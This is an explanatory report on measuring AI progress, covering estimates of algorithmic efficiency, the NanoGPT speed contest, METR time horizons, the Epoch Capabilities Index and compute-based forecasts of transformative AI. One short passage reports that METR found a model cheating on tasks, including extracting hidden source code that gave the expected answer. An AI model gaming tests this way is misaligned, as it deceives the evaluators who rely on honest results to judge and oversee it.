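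Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if the two were independent. If much of the efficiency gain depends on scale, slower growth in chip performance or spending would slow both.

More compute may also help researchers find better methods. At small scale, a method with a better scaling exponent may look no better than a well-tuned old one, so a group that can run only small experiments might discard it. The opposite happens too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." University groups, which write most AI papers, are the least able to test methods at large scale.

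Another problem is that the measured rate of progress depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with steadily more compute and changes nothing else. Its efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from statistics on existing models. The best known, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. It fitted a scaling law in which newer methods have the same effect as a larger model and more data, trying about 90 versions of the formula and choosing the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. The compute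 needed for a given error halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. Over the period, added compute improved models more than better methods did.

This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has objected that this is false and can bias the result. Leading developers may have both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. The Epoch AI article, whose author worked on the 2024 study, accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

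A year later, Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of prediction error. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + quality of methods.

Estimates of k from families of models that one developer had trained by the same recipe averaged 0.168. Among leading models, the quality term rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

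The result depends heavily on k, because k divides the exponent. Enough data was available for only three model families, all from Meta. The estimates were 5× a year for LLaMA, 4× for LLaMA 2 and 20× for LLaMA 3.1. Including the statistical error in each estimate, the range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them and fits a line to the decline in compute over time. The median line gives a decline of 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights gives 60×.

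| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Scores on easy tests, small models | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Prediction error, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Prediction error | 3× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | to 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
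| Epoch AI's author, best guess | 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up to an existing capability | 16–60× | 2–200× |

The ranges are of different kinds. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the 25% change in exponents, while MIRI's is an 80% interval for the following year, around a central guess of 20×. Epoch AI also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64×, calculated from updated data.

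Over five years, growth of 2.1× a year compounds to 41×, 3× a year to 243×, and 20× a year to 3.2 million×.

Much of the gap between MIRI's figures and the others comes from counting compute differently. A developer that is catching up can train its model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute for the larger model, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation is therefore much better evidence of how quickly competitors can follow than of how quickly the leaders can advance.

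MIRI's method also relies on only a few models for each line. One capability level in its results gives a rate of 30,000× a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. Recent models also use more compute when answering, which offsets part of the saving in training. If developers have learned to train for the benchmarks themselves, every estimate based on benchmarks is too high.

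*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates near 3× a year: the halving time of 8 months from the 2024 study, a figure of 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of 3× from another study by Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three measurements of the same thing would be, because Amodei's number is a guess and the study by Gundlach and colleagues starts from the prices of open models and divides out the fall in hardware prices.

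A rate of a few times a year seems the safest estimate for the leading models. The evidence does not let us choose confidently between 2× and 10×.

### Better data and better methods

Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text dataset. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, instead of using prediction error, which isn't comparable across datasets.

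At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a 12× gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. Changing both together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. This is about a third of the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give, because the gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues' components do.

The balance could well be different for leading models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while a large model may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. The test set also favours ordinary English prose, and The Pile, which includes patents, program code and medical papers, did worse on it than the older collection it followed.

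Still, the result helps explain how efficiency could rise quickly while designs changed slowly. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency rose 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

### The NanoGPT speed contest

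A public contest keeps the hardware and the goal fixed, so contestants can only improve the software. They train a small GPT-2-style language model on eight H100s until its error falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the history up to autumn 2025. The latest time in the table comes from a post on X by Wang (2026) and lacks independent confirmation.

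| Date | Time | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15× |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3× |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds | 1.8× |

The total gain was about 35× in a little over two years. Most of it came in the first year, when contestants could apply known techniques to a simple starting program. From January 2025 to June 2026, the gain was 2.3×, or about 1.8× a year.

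The contest measures time rather than operations, so it also rewards programs that use the chip better. Contestants moved one part of the model to 8-bit numbers and reorganized how the eight chips exchange results. These changes make the chips compute faster or sit idle less, but they don't reduce the number of operations. The gains may also be specific to a small model and a short run. But many of the techniques behind the 2025 record had appeared only in the contest's code, so a count of papers would have missed them.

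AI agents have begun to compete. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two coding agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. This improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. By the company's account, the agents could make progress by trying many variations, but each small gain used a lot of compute.

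The cost of matching the original GPT-2 has also fallen, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, according to Andrej Karpathy, who started the program behind the speed contest (quoted in Willison 2026). That 600-fold drop, or 2.5× a year, is partly due to cheaper hardware. If computing power per dollar improved by 30% to 41% a year, as Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate, hardware accounts for a factor of 6 to 11 over seven years. Better software and data would account for the remaining factor of 54 to 95, or 1.8× to 1.9× a year. That rate is close to the contest's recent pace and to the 2.1× from Gundlach and colleagues, but well below the estimates based on leading models.

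### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws and most estimates of algorithmic progress concern pre-training. Many of the largest recent gains have come from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, writing out its reasoning, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and has a 10% chance of success per attempt, it will solve 81% of the problems at least once and can learn from those successes. With a 0.1% chance, it will solve fewer than 2% and have almost no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning may therefore depend on scale much as the Transformer does. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger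 ones, but says nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

Research can also change how much models gain from additional compute. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning methods changed the slope of the training curve. If this result holds, those methods would be more useful to developers with more compute.

There is very little evidence on the yearly rate of progress in post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move from conventional to early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as ten times the training compute would have. Epoch AI also lists this estimate, but it covers a single change and does not show that developers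 can repeat the gain every year.

### Computation at answer time

Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer. On several benchmarks, scores rise by roughly the same amount each time the length of the reasoning multiplies by a given factor. If ten times as many tokens added 15 points, going from 50% to 80% would take 100 times as many. Developers can get large gains with few extra tokens while answers are short, but in this example each further 15 points would take ten times as many extra tokens as the previous 15.

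Training uses compute once, whereas longer reasoning uses extra compute on every question. A model like Chinchilla needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose the developer can get the same improvement either by training with ten times the compute or by letting the model write 10,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000.

| | Longer reasoning | Larger training run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | about 220 billion |
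| Training compute | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute per answer | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^14 FLOP |

Compared with a larger training run, longer reasoning saves about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP in training but uses about 10^15 FLOP more per answer, so the larger training run uses less compute in total after roughly 5.5 billion answers. A service that answered a billion questions a day would reach that point within a week. For a few hard research problems, longer reasoning would use far less compute.

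## Measured AI capability beside the growth in chips and papers

Analysts mostly track the capability of AI models with two measures whose records go back several years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before.

### Exhausted tests and the ECI

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The top models then score close to the maximum, so the benchmarks can't measure further progress.

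The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to well over half in about six months. The benchmark tests how efficiently a model learns what to do in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 and 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the lower score comes from a neutral harness and the higher one from a harness that rival developers can't use. A chart running from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September would therefore include about 37 points that came from a change in the test setup.

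The ECI gets around saturation by linking tests. Epoch AI uses scores from 41 benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on one scale, fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve as Ho and colleagues. If several models have scores on both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, those scores show how much harder the new test is. Epoch AI can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if the two have hardly any tests in common. The comparison depends on these links, so if developers train their models specifically for a linking test, the resulting error affects the whole scale.

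An ECI value is abstract, but Epoch AI converts it back into expected scores. GPT-5 mini has an ECI about three points higher than GPT-5 nano (142.0 versus 138.8), and it solved more than twice as much of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (19% versus 8%).

A single number also hides uneven abilities. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. So no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

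Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. In September 2026, it estimated that the score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

### How METR measures the time horizon

To build its measure, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve to the success rates, which in simplified form is

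p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than 10 minutes.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times are for people new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and that someone who already knows it would often be faster. A model also does not succeed half the time on every task near its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and never solved another third.

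When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, the recent trend became noticeably steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

On the old tasks, growth since 2024 was about 10× a year, so much of the 17× depends on which tasks METR used. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. (It corrected a mistake in its fitting in March, after publishing these figures.)

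Long horizons are especially uncertain. The enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

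### How reliable the time horizon is

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times affect the results. METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the average as exact. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. This reasoning would not hold if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not check.

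The same proportional increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allows a curved relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, rather than assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth in time horizons up to 2024 may have been progress through the range where difficulty hardly rises.

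Models can also cheat. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

### METR's November 2026 update

In November, METR published results from a further set of tasks, including some estimated to take people much longer than the old ones and some that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows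 tenfold a year.

The original time-horizon paper (Kwa and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025) allows a rough check of the reported trend. It put the time horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 39 minutes. Astra, released 21 months later, reached 40 hours, which is about six doublings, or one about every three and a half months. The two models were tested on different tasks, but the result agrees with the trend.

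Models did much worse on the judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer, which may explain why progress has been faster on such tasks.

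| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes (original tasks) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a work week (latest tasks) |

The two measures have moved together. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about three times a year, or once every four months. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

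### Growth rates side by side

| Quantity | Growth a year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips | 1.62× | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| World's installed AI computing power | 2.6× | year to November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Machine-learning papers on arXiv | 1.18× | 2022–2026 | Goldsmith-Pinkham |
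| AI publications in computer science | 1.09× | 2013–2024 | Stanford HAI |
| Best ECI score | +14 points | since September 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 50% time horizon, long run | 3.6× | 2019–2025 | METR |
| 50% time horizon, recent | 10× to 17× | since 2024 | METR |

The fact that 10 is more than 5 doesn't show that capability grows faster than compute, because the ECI has no natural zero. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose from 150 to 167, or 11%. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, the same progress would be a rise of 1.5%. By the five-point rule, it is also a tenfold rise in the time horizon. None of these figures is more correct than the others, and none shows how much more useful the models became.

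The rates also don't show what caused what, because any two quantities that grow steadily will lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other on suitable scales. Machine-learning papers double about every 4.2 years, and in that time the ECI rises by about 59 points at its current pace, more than the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Nobody would expect that gain if conferences simply accepted twice as many papers, but a naive fit would imply it. Separating the causes requires data in which the inputs don't all rise together.

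### How much training compute explains

Comparing many models released around the same time is one way to get such data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing. With y as the score, they fitted

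ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The period term represents methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term represents what a company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder covers everything else about a model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

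Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance. For the best models, it explained 80–90%. The gain from Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 |
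| Other features of the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

That breakdown depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues took their estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. This is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 had used as much compute as Grok 4, compute's contribution under the same formula would be +2.2 instead of +2.9. That is still most of the gain, and Mertens and colleagues also found that compute was the dominant factor when they left out every model with a LifeArchitect.ai estimate.

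Many of the 809 models are also closely related. Most come from a public leaderboard of open models, where 770 entries are versions of 211 base models. These versions are usually assigned their base model's compute, so differences among versions of the same model fall into the remainder that compute does not explain. This helps explain why compute accounts for so little across the full sample.

The study leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding the ten reasoning models in its dataset reduced the estimated contribution of compute to progress among the leading models, though compute remained the largest factor. The results therefore describe the period before reasoning models took the lead.

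Methods mattered much more at lower scores. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the drop.

### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a theory instead. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and that efficiency improves according to how much compute researchers have for experiments. In that case,

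growth of horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute),

where e is the horizon's response to training compute and r is the response of methods to experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate and that rate halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

To test whether e is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family uses nearly the same methods. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for the balance of model size and data. They estimated e at 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. But two families are very little evidence, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The slope also seemed to flatten for the largest models.

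Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability delayed by seven years instead of two.

Adding researchers' labor to the theory changes the result only slightly: halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But the theory assumes that AI doing research can't make up for a shortage of compute, so it isn't evidence against that possibility. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect because more investment in methods would partly offset the limits on compute.

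Recent results already differ from the forecast. If the reported work-week horizon is right, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away, and models would reach it in 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling. That pace, about tenfold a year, is also hard to explain with the theory. With e at 0.454, a fivefold yearly increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by only 2.1. Better methods would have to be worth another 32× in compute each year to make up the difference, far above most estimates of algorithmic progress. Either methods improved unusually fast or reinforcement learning changed how the horizon responds to compute.

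### What sped up in 2024

Growth in the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips slowed while the ECI began to rise faster. Rated speed grew about 78% a year from the A100 (2020) to the H100 (2022), about 50% a year from the H100 to the B200 (2024), and about a third a year from the B200 to Rubin (2026). If faster chips had caused the speed-up in capability, chip progress should have accelerated at about the same time or somewhat earlier. The large jump in 8-bit speed came only with Rubin, too late to explain a change in 2024.

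Total computing power fits somewhat better. Purchases grew about sixfold in 2023, and developers could have used those chips to train the models of 2024. But they have grown only 2.5-fold a year since, and the ECI's growth has not slowed. Machine-learning papers on arXiv grew 18% a year both before and after 2024.

The clearest change at the time was in how developers trained their models. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company has since published its models' pre-training errors. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* interprets them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The evidence is limited because OpenAI changed how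 its models split text into tokens during the period and, by its own account, tested them on only a small amount of text.

Mertens and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their main estimate, shared methods improved up to the first half of 2024 and not at all afterwards. Since they excluded reasoning models, the estimate would not include progress that came mainly through reasoning.

The date of the speed-up is too uncertain to settle the matter. Epoch AI estimates that it began in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports a doubling time on METR's older tasks of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden one.

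Whether progress sped up again in 2026 depends on the company. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Naam argues that part of Anthropic's gain in the public record came from catching up with the leaders, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other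 inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents succeed at work given to them by the company's own researchers, which can be compared with results on benchmark tasks. The agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

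Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives a rough time horizon for real work. (The calculation takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges.)

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Each curve is based on only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, Naam gets the same 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and gives 9 minutes for Google.

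Naam calculates that horizons projected from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and notes that an expert may do a benchmark task up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. OpenAI's figures may also understate progress, because researchers tend to give agents harder or different tasks as they improve.

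The relevant horizon depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code and discard the failures, so a 50% success rate may save a lot of time. When checking takes as long as doing the work, a 50% rate saves little time, and recent progress would be much harder to notice.

Studies of software output also show activity growing more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A bottleneck could explain this. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast makes the whole process 1.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%, unless AI also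 sped up design, testing and review.

Adoption is growing at a moderate pace. The share of US firms that reported using AI on the same Census question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. The figure doesn't measure how much firms use AI, so one that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized its whole business.

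### The distance to transformative AI

AI would meet Karnofsky's definition if it could do most people's jobs unaided and at a similar cost. METR's main results cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are a small part of the economy. METR says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over time, and goals that no program can score.

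Cost may be a smaller obstacle than ability, at least for highly paid work. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than most jobs pay, but OpenAI's researchers evidently consider the agents worth it. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. The researchers still have to supervise the agents, which succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

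Karnofsky's other routes to transformative AI depend on the effects of a technology, and the effects measured so far are much smaller than those routes require. If every industry's output rose 30%, as software releases did, the gain would equal about 13 years of ordinary growth at 2% a year. That is large, but far smaller than the change after the industrial revolution, when output per person grew many times over. Software downloads also did not rise with releases, so the value to users may have grown by much less than 30%.

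AI comes closest to the definition in software, where agents can already finish some self-contained projects that would take a professional a week. If AI became similarly reliable at work without checkable answers, productivity figures might change quickly, though probably only after firms had time to reorganize. METR's judgment tasks are an early test of whether that reliability is spreading, and so far models have not passed it.

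## Models and forecasts that derive transformative AI from these trends

Forecasters have derived dates for transformative AI from hardware trends since at least the 1990s. The earliest forecasts compare computers with the brain, and later ones also account for the cost of training, the difficulty of research and the possibility that AI will do the research itself.

### Comparing chips with the brain

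In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain.

Moravec started from the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives the calculation. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A vision program needed around 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes

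10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which puts the estimate for the whole brain at 10^14 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few percent of that.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used several estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He treated the software as a separate problem. Ray Kurzweil popularized the same kind of argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimating the brain's processing power at 10^16 calculations a second.

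Much of the petaflop's significance comes from a later study, Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. One method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 connections (synapses), each of which passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, imitating all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software.

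The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000. At the long-run growth rate of Nvidia's 16-bit speeds, chips take 19 years to improve that much, so a forecast based on brain comparisons alone could easily be off by a decade in either direction.

Single chips passed Moravec's figure in 2017 and Carlsmith's between 2022 and 2024, depending on the number format, so Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly good. But reaching either figure did not enable a chip to do a person's work, because that also requires a trained model.

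A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Training xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times as much, and the model still couldn't do many things that an adult can. Either the brain does more computation than Carlsmith thought likely, or it learns by a much better method, perhaps partly because evolution gave it a useful structure to start with.

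### Cotra's model of when training becomes affordable

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. She worked at Open Philanthropy, which published the report as a work in progress that did not represent its institutional view. Her forecasting model treats compute as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, and has four parts.

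Cotra first estimated the compute required with the methods of 2020. She used six comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

| Anchor | Compute required | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain uses while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, each training example takes seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples of hours or days | 30% |
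| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Model with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains used over the course of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | 10% |

Longer examples increase training compute because the model has to run for the whole example before it gets any feedback. Suppose a model uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and needs 10^13 examples. Training takes 10^29 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and almost 10^34 if each lasts a day.

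The other three parts of the model determine when a developer can afford that much compute. Cotra started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of US output. She also assumed better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.

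The result was a median date of 2052. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research would be enough, and partly because short training examples looked more promising.

Two of her assumptions have held up well. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, which means compute per dollar grows 32% a year. That is close to the 30% that Epoch AI finds and the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find. Together, her price and spending figures imply a largest training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

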